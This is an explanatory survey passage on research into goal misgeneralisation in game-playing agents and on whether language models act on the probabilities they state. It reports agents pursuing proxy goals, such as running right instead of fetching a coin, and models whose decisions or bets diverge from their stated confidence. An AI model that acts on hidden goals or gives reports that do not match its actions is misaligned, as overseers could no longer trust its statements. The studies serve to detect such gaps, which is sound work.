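When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels (about 2,000), the agent went for displaced coins far more often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread only over the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere.

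Other games need more variety. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed the cheese.

An agent can also learn a proxy that doesn't fit the reward perfectly. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless.

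*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave a proxy goal in place if the levels that expose it are rare enough. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in a thousand, and an agent that always goes right misses it in 45% of those. The agent loses less than 0.05% of the available reward, so training hardly penalises the wrong rule.

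It also proves that a different objective, minimax expected regret, is robust to this problem. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score, and minimax training aims to keep it low on whichever mix of levels is worst for the agent. In practice, a search looks for such levels and the agent trains on them. For the agent that always goes right, those are the levels with displaced coins, where its regret is 45% instead of 0.05%. But the search can only find levels that the designer's generator can produce. In the original CoinRun experiment, the generator never moved the coin, so a search could not have found those levels.

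### Predicting goals from the training history

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour instead of shape. Neither choice was wrong, because the training reward had never distinguished between the two features. The preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

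Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and many of these agents had a second stage of training with another object. They then tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered in training.

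They first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to describe with one score per object, where a larger difference in scores means a more reliable preference. For the 108 agents trained without a distracting second object, they fitted scores to three quarters of the choices, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because these agents had never had to choose between two objects.

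That figure describes predictions from an agent's other choices. To predict from training history alone, Brown and Young built a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a target value. We can illustrate this by assuming that all features start at zero and gain value equally fast. Let the target be 1:

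| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross in total | Red ring in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so red and ring together need to gain only another 0.5. The ring gains little and the cross keeps its old value, so the model predicts the agent will prefer red crosses even though red rings were its most recent goal.

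The real agents showed the same three effects: values from the first stage persisted, a feature shared by both goals grew stronger, and that shared feature limited the new feature's value. In the full model, Brown and Young also let some features gain value faster than others and let training on one feature affect another. They fitted 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

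An investigator could use this method to forecast an agent's goal before testing it, but only after training many similar agents on the same kind of task. The investigator can't assume that an inductive bias found in one experiment will hold in another. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, although both teams used the same algorithm to train convolutional networks on mazes. Brown and Young tested one architecture and trained only one agent on each sequence of tasks.

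### Looking inside game agents

Researchers can also examine the network itself, instead of testing an agent or studying its training history. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this with a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They used attribution, which traces an output back to a hidden layer to see what raised or lowered that output. One layer contained features that responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects, and they could see how each feature affected the critic's estimate of success.

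They tested this reading by editing the network's weights to blind it to particular hazards, then recording why it failed in 10,000 levels:

| Network | Failed at buzzsaws | Failed at enemies moving left | Failed at enemies moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
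| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the predicted effects, so the features did influence the agent's moves. But the original agent failed more than twice as often when buzzsaws were truly invisible as the edited agent did when they were visible, so the network must also have detected buzzsaws in ways these features didn't capture.

Attribution also did little to show how an agent would respond to a displaced coin. Hilton and colleagues found that coins raised the critic's estimate. A yellow-brown background shape next to a wall once briefly raised it from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misidentified the shape as a coin. But coins always appeared at the end of their levels, so a response to coins in general could not be distinguished from a response to coins beside the last wall. In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained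 on a slightly different version of the game, a coin had no significant effect on the critic at any stage of a level.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that a network develops interpretable features only for things that vary in training. When they trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable, depending on the rater and the training run. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. They call the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, keeping the coin in one place during training makes an agent both hard to interpret and bad at generalising.

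*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent with several goals that depended on context. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the top right corner. The researchers identified 11 channels, or groups of activations, that seemed to track the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze. The agent's behaviour didn't change if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but if the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, the agent behaved as though its own cheese had moved there.

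This experiment shows what information the channels contain and lets someone redirect the agent. It isn't enough to predict in which new mazes the agent will go for the cheese, because that depends on how the network chooses between its goals.

The most detailed account of a game agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained without a model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. They trained linear probes to read two predictions about each square of the board from the network's activations: whether the character would step onto the square again, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

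The probes predicted both far better than probes that saw only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to revise a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait.

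Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels in which the character could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. The agent normally chose the short route. They added vectors from the probes to its activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the character took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% when they used random vectors. For boxes, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

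The decoded plan both predicts the agent's moves and helps to cause them, unlike the beliefs that probes found in the flight recommendation models. This agent therefore looks much more like the planning robot than the robot with a lookup table. But an observer has to show the network each level to get a forecast for it, and doesn't get a general rule. For unusual levels, such as ones with extra boxes or walls that appear during play, Bush and colleagues give examples of sensible plans but no success rate.

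A plan may also leave the goal ambiguous. If every training level had its targets along the right-hand wall, the arrows would lead to that wall whether the agent had learned to look for targets or for the wall. To tell which it had learned, someone would still have to move the targets, or at least show the network a level with the targets elsewhere.

### An orbit predictor and the law of gravity

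A network that only makes predictions can also learn a rule that works on its training task but fails elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay put.

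Two kinds of knowledge could explain this success. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from geometric patterns, such as the fact that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's laws explain those patterns and can also be used to calculate other quantities, including the force on a planet. The training task rewards both kinds of knowledge equally, as CoinRun rewarded both "go to the coin" and "go right".

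Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to tell such possibilities apart. The probe treats the trained network as a learner and reveals its prior over functions through the way it extrapolates from small datasets. It works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate for the hidden state behind each input. For orbits, this is the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Invent a small dataset in which the output depends only on that state.
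3. Train a copy of the network on the dataset.
4. Record the copy's answers for inputs outside the dataset.
5. Repeat with other invented outputs, and check whether the answers depend on the state.

A simpler task shows what the last step measures. A counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each input is a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Each invented dataset randomly assigns an output of 0 or 1 to every position. A copy that generalises by position must give both lists the same answer. Copies should also give different answers to lists ending at positions 2 and 3 in many of the datasets. If they don't, they have merged the two positions. The probe scores the two properties separately, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative.

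Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state, and retrained copies of the orbit predictor on them. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They then retrained the network to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They also retrained it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't include the distance.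 A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law on all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on the line of positions and on Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles. Almost all the networks' top-ranked moves were legal, but their scores were mixed on the line and poor on Othello. On the five-position line, a recurrent network called an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating equal positions alike and 0.92 for telling different ones apart, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. On Othello, the LSTM's scores fell to 0.56 and 0.61.

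The Othello networks seemed to generalise based on which moves were legal rather than on the whole board. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the transformer scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. A network retrained to reconstruct the board often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. So for Othello, the probe pointed to at least part of a rule that the network used.

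Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with the force for ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model that could apply Newton's law might still have failed because it didn't identify the law as relevant.

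### Objections to the probe

The data may explain part of the difficulty with orbits. In the main simulations, planets are so light that their masses have no visible effect on their paths, so a network given only the paths can't infer a planet's mass. But the force depends on that mass, and the method that recovered Newton's law was given the mass directly. Its success shows that the law can be found from the true state, which is easier than finding it from the sequence of positions.

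Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces, which removes the effect of its mass. In the larger test, they included two known forces from every system they later tested. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, so that both bodies' motion carried information about the masses. This network did no better, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, so missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

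The choice of state is a more lasting problem. With a finite number of states, the probe only tests whether two inputs have the same state, so it doesn't matter how the network represents them. For orbits, it uses distances between states and linear functions of states, both of which depend on the coordinates. A network that represented each orbit by the shape of its ellipse and the planet's place on it might have much the same information as the Newtonian state and still score badly on the probe. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator must supply the candidate state, and that the probe can't discover what a network uses instead.

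The five formulas are also weaker evidence than they seem for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each of the five searches used a different random set of 1,000 predictions from the same retrained network. If m₁ is the planet's mass, which never exceeds a thousandth in the simulation's units, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is nearly constant, so the search that returned it probably found no pattern. The results are at least as consistent with a network that predicts forces badly everywhere as with one that switches between laws.

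The probe's scores also vary with the amount of retraining, so each pair of scores describes both the network and the retraining procedure. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for treating equal boards alike and 0.36 for telling different ones apart. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

Finally, it is doubtful that the scores predict how well a network will learn new tasks. Vafa and colleagues claim that they do, based on three tasks about the Othello board, such as judging which colour has more tiles. They combined the two scores into a ratio and reported its correlations with task accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, omitting the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same values with negative signs, so networks with higher ratios did worse. One untrained network with an extreme ratio strongly affects the correlations,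 but they remain negative without it.

The comparison includes pretrained and untrained networks of the same five types. Pretraining improved accuracy on every task for every type but lowered the ratio for four of the five. A low probe score therefore doesn't mean that a network learned nothing useful for other tasks.

The failure on forces doesn't depend on that ratio. A network that predicted orbits almost perfectly still couldn't predict the forces behind them, even after retraining on examples. Vafa and colleagues contrast this network with one by Lemos and colleagues (2023), which recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but only after its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

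## Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Unlike a game agent or an orbit predictor, a language model can state a probability when asked. If it based its decisions on that probability, an observer would have little need for extraction algorithms or probes. But the stated probability could also be plausible text unrelated to what the model does. In the medical prediction tasks described earlier, GPT-3.5-turbo made predictions using a different prior from the one it reported.

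*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways to check whether a model's decisions match its stated probabilities without knowing its utility function. The utility function matters because a model that puts the chance of disease at 30% and treats the patient is consistent if it considers a missed case much worse than a needless treatment, but inconsistent if it considers them equally bad.

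### Two checks that need no utility function

The researchers present the same patient to a model in two separate conversations. The model states the probability of disease in one and makes a decision in the other, so the stated probability can't influence the decision. The researchers know the true diagnosis but never show it to the model.

The first check is whether the model's decision carries information about the patient's condition that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose the model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If it decided from the 30% alone, with some randomness, the disease should be about as common among the 40 as among the 60. If 20 of the 40 are sick but only 10 of the 60 are, the model must have used information about these patients that its stated probability did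 not include.

How heavily the model weighs each kind of error affects how many of the 100 patients get the diagnosis, but not which ones, so the researchers don't need to know these weights. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate either. If 60 of the 100 patients were sick, the model would be badly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. It would still pass the test if the disease were equally common among the patients who got the diagnosis and those who didn't.

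The check assumes that the model's utility depends only on the decision and the true diagnosis. If a model were more cautious with older patients, age would affect its decisions, and it could fail the check if age predicted disease beyond what the stated probability captured. Yamin and colleagues exclude such preferences because they could explain any behaviour without any beliefs about the disease.

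The second check is whether the model's choices shift systematically with the stated probability. The researchers sort the patients into five groups, from lowest stated probability to highest. If the model had only two options, the share of patients it diagnosed would have to move in one direction from group to group. But it can also defer, and nobody knows whether it treats deferring as better suited to sick or healthy patients. A computer therefore searches for a weight between 0 and 1 for each option, representing how much more attractive the option becomes when the patient is sick, such that the average weight of the model's choices rises from each group to the next.

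For example, suppose ruling out the disease has a weight of 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. If the model rules out the disease in 90% of one group and defers on the rest, the average weight is 0.05. If it rules out the disease in 60% of the next group, defers on 30% and diagnoses 10%, the average rises to 0.25. The model fails only if no choice of weights makes the average rise from each group to the next, so the researchers don't have to specify the model's preferences.

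The search can also reverse the weights, so a model that diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability rose would still pass, with weights that favour wrong diagnoses. Armstrong and Mindermann described this reversal, which is a general limit on such tests. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains the behaviour.

### Results in four medical settings

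Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four medical settings. The structural heart disease and diabetes settings used real records. The other two, children with fever and children who wouldn't stop crying, used patients drawn from probability models built by a specialist. Each setting had 200 patients, and each model answered five times per patient.

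In all 16 combinations of model and setting, a statistical test found that the model's decision contained information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability did not. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove this extra information. To measure it, the researchers predicted the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

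| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% |

The reduction is clearly above zero in eight of the 16 cases. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is fair for fever and diabetes but less so for heart disease. The true omissions may be larger, because a choice among three options can reveal only part of the other information a model picked up.

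On the second check, nine combinations passed clearly, six were borderline, and only Llama on fever failed, by a small margin. But a good result on either check can mean little by itself. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored zero on diabetes in both the error reduction and the rise between groups, as it would if it gave nearly every patient the same decision, since a constant decision carries no information.

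Leftover information can arise without the model concealing anything, because the probability and the decision come from separate runs, which may weigh the patient's details differently. Rounding can also produce it. A model that reports both 27% and 33% as 30%, but decides on the unrounded figure, will diagnose the patients at 33% more often and fail the first check.

A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. If a model gives a 10% risk of diabetes for people who exercise and 30% for those who don't, and estimates that half of a group exercises, it should give the group a 20% risk. Yamin and colleagues found that models often violated this rule, including models that did well on the two checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures this inconsistency by how much money a set of bets would be guaranteed to make against a model that trades at its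 stated probabilities. For GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, the guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% on only 6 of 100 occasions.

Yamin and colleagues prove that their two checks are the most anyone can test from stated beliefs, decisions and diagnoses without assumptions about utility. A model that passes both is indistinguishable from some agent that really holds the stated beliefs and chooses roughly in line with its utility. But a model that acted on one set of probabilities and always reported half of each would still pass, because halving changes neither the order of the patients nor the information in the report. If it treated at a stated 10%, an observer would infer that it considers missed cases nine times as bad as needless treatments, when it really treats at 20% and considers them four times as bad. Policies A and B looked alike for the same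 reason, and telling such models apart requires someone to set how bad each kind of error is.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set the costs in the prompt. They assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief, and they treat each answer as a noisy reflection of z rather than as the belief itself. If one number per case can explain a model's answers to many different questions, the model behaves as if it had a belief.

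They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- deciding whether to screen a person for chronic kidney disease, based on a health survey;
- judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, based on a transcript of what one of the other players could see;
- forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

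Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges and in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 specified when to act, in three framings with four versions each:

| r | Act if the probability is at least | Bet: win if the event is real, lose if not | Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm |
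|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | win 2, lose 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | win 4, lose 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | win 9, lose 1 | 9 |
| 19 | 5% | win 19, lose 1 | 19 |

The versions in each row call for the same action. With r = 4, a bet on an event with probability p gains 4p and loses 1 − p on average, so it is worth taking when p exceeds 20%. The decision threshold formula also gives 20% when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Together, the answers narrow down z. For example, a model that screens a patient at r = 9 but not at r = 4 acts as though the probability were between 10% and 20%, whatever probability it states.

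For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder fit a threshold t and a slope β, which give the chance that the model says yes:

odds of yes = (odds of z / odds of t)^β

When z = t, the odds of screening are even. Suppose t is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and a patient's z is one third (odds of 1 to 2). With β = 2, the odds of screening are 4 to 1, so the model screens such patients 80% of the time. With β = 10, it screens them 99.9% of the time. The slope must be positive, which rules out the reversed preferences that the checks by Yamin and colleagues allow.

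The researchers fitted these curves on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the answers to the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and weak ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, made no noticeable difference.

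The stated number alone usually predicted almost as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, it had over 90% of their predictive power, counting only concordance above 0.5. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated number gave at least 0.86. For weak models, it fell much further short of the other answers.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated the first of the two checks with z in place of the stated probability. For capable models, the leftover information was below 5% on a scale relative to how common the event was. But this version is easier to pass, because they estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking.

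### Following an instructed threshold

A high concordance shows that a model's answers rank the cases in the same order, but not that the model acts at the right point. The fitted thresholds can show whether it does. If a model follows the instruction to screen at 20%, its fitted threshold should be 20%, and the same is true when it is given the matching bet or costs instead. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds, Qwen3 32B was second, and Gemma 3 4B was furthest off.

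The scale of z comes from the stated probabilities, because the fit requires their average to equal z. If the instructed threshold is 20% and the fitted one is 10%, the model may be disobeying the instruction, or it may be stating half the probability it acts on. Comparing the three framings helps to separate these explanations, because halving every stated probability would shift the thresholds equally in all of them. In weak models, the thresholds differed between framings and were often higher for a bet than for the same decision in other words, so distorted stated probabilities can't fully explain the results. Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could reflect risk aversion. The differences between framings had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

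Policy A's past decisions did not show whether it kept beliefs separate from costs. A strong language model seems to keep them separate, at least when the prompt states the costs and the threshold is between 5% and 33%.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. They asked models questions with known answers and let them decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining scored zero. Answering scores better than declining on average only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% for λ = 4 and 99% for λ = 100. The models almost always answered, and their behaviour barely changed as λ rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

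The table covers penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how far the stated confidence was from the threshold when a decision conflicted with that confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Distance from the threshold when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
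| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | 5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 14 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 21 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 46 points |

In most of Qwen's conflicts, its stated confidence was close to the threshold for answering, so a little noise in that confidence could account for many of them. GPT-5-nano missed the threshold by much more. It rated its chance of being right at about even and still answered, at penalties that made answering worthwhile only with confidence of 91% or more. Applying the correct rule to the models' own stated confidence would have improved every score. All ten models Wang and colleagues tested would have done better still by declining every question, because their stated confidence was far too high.

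The two studies used mostly different models, and the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study are newer. The studies also tested different kinds of decisions. "Screen" and "don't screen" are both ordinary answers, while declining to answer goes against a habit that Wang and colleagues think models learned in training. A model might therefore follow an instructed threshold in one kind of decision and ignore it in another.

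*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a different result from a similar choice. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then either gave the answer to a fictitious user or said they didn't know. Their confidence tracked whether they gave the answer more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right.

### Betting against a stated forecast

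The evidence that models don't act on their stated probabilities comes from an earlier group of models. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events. They then showed each model a market price for the event and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market price implies 30%. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated or decoded probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

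The models could do the arithmetic. When the event was a fair coin landing heads and the market put it at 25% or 75%, all but one of them bet on the right side. But the market price also gives a model information it didn't have when it made its forecast. A model might reasonably trust the market more than itself and revise its forecast from 60% to 32%. It should still bet on the event, but its estimate is now so close to the market's that noise could easily make it bet the other way.

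That could lower the match rate to about half, but not below half. A tendency to back the market's favourite would explain a rate below half, since a model that forecasts 60% would then bet against an event priced at 30%. Pal and colleagues didn't test for this, but they found that each model's bets mostly went the same way under two different utility functions, which suggests a stable rule that doesn't follow the stated forecast.

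In a second experiment, the models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but Mistral's stated confidence and a measure of Llama's confidence based on word probabilities each had almost no relationship to whether the model searched. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models generally defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller models.

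Across these experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance, though both figures come from only seven models. Pal and colleagues leave open whether their methods failed to measure the models' beliefs or the models failed to act on them. Smolin and Wilder's results support a third possibility, that the link was weak in these models and has grown stronger in newer ones, but they didn't repeat the test with market prices.

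### Reasoning and action

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the same model can reason differently about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without giving a number. They then drew five probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

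The model may not assign a single probability of disease to a patient before it starts to reason. The probabilities it stated after one piece of reasoning helped to predict the decisions it made after another, but probabilities stated after the same reasoning usually predicted those decisions better. If a hospital wants to explain a decision to a patient and asks the model in a new conversation how likely the disease was, the answer may reflect different reasoning from that behind the decision.

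Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to read an agent's beliefs from inside the network instead of relying on the probabilities it stated. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid of text characters in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the agent's moves how much it valued each state.

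The belief-action gap is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one under the decoded belief. Suppose the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is in a square where only going left gains a point, and a 40% chance that it is in one where only going right does. Going left is then worth 0.6 points on average and going right 0.4, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.2. An agent that knew its square could always gain the point, which is 0.4 more than going left is worth without that knowledge.

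Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probes found the agent's exact position in 35% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The agent could see the whole grid, including its own position, so a vague decoded belief may come from the limits of the probe rather than uncertainty in the agent. The last words of the reasoning may encode the chosen move and no longer the position. The gap also depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. Part of the larger gap before reasoning could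 come from this poor fit.

Using the agent's own reports avoids the first problem. Okcu and colleagues stopped the agent's reasoning at many points and asked for its preferred move and six reports about the state of the grid. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one report changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. In three illustrative cases, the agent walked into a wall while correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the wall was there.

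Editing the text of the agent's reasoning affected its moves much more than editing its activations. When the researchers inserted a sentence declaring the agent's second choice correct, the agent always switched to that move if its probability for the move it eventually made was below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Okcu and colleagues tried only a few kinds of activation edit, at one group of words, so others might work better. This evidence suggests that reading the agent's reasoning is a better way to predict its next move than decoding its position.

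### Is the number a belief?

On one philosophical view, a system has beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder cite this view but don't defend it. They claim only that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

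The concordance results are consistent with such a sceptic's view. A model could produce them without ever estimating a probability, by only counting a patient's risk factors, such as age, high blood pressure and diabetes. With a higher count, it would state a higher probability and screen and bet more readily. A single number would then predict all 16 of its answers very well, and a second number would add nothing. But a count of three risk factors is neither above nor below 20%, so the model would have no basis for applying a stated probability threshold.

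Compliance with the thresholds is therefore better evidence. Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to two framings and predicted the third, and did the same with domains. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate. A count of risk factors for kidney disease would not carry over to Werewolf, at least not with the same thresholds. In the strongest models, z works like a probability across very different subjects, whatever it measures.

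That still doesn't show that the network stores z. The models were asked to reason first, so a strong model may write that the patient's risk is about 15%, compare this with the 20% in the prompt, and decline to screen. It would do the same under every framing without having held any estimate before it began to write. Unlike the lookup-table robot, this model uses a number, but it works it out afresh each time. That may be good enough for predicting decisions, but it is less so for judging whether a model lied about its risk estimate, since a lie has to conflict with something the model believed when it spoke.

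The latent number is also a posterior, so it isn't enough to determine the model's prior. A z of 31% could come from a prior of 10% and evidence with L = 4, or from a prior of 18% and evidence with L = 2. The two would lead to different answers if the doctor withdrew an invalid test result. An observer could remove the result from the prompt and ask again, but the new answer would come with new reasoning, and Smolin and Wilder's experiment suggests that the reasoning alone can shift the answer.

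## Risk aversion and trade-off weights in language models' choices

The strongest models in the last section followed decision thresholds given in the prompt, but most people who ask a model to choose for them don't specify how to weigh the options. Someone who wants help with an investment, for example, rarely says how much return she would give up for a steadier one, so the model has to apply an unstated weighting. If the prompt describes the risks, the weights are again the only unknown in the equation from the patient example, and an observer can infer them from the model's choices.

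In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of portfolios. Each prompt gave the two portfolios' expected annual returns and standard deviations, which measure how widely the returns may vary. The model had to answer with only A or B.

### Output scores as utilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and then draws one at random, favouring high scores. If u(A) and u(B) are the logits of the two answers and τ is the temperature, then

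odds of A over B = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

At a temperature of 1, a lead of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, so the model answers A 73% of the time.

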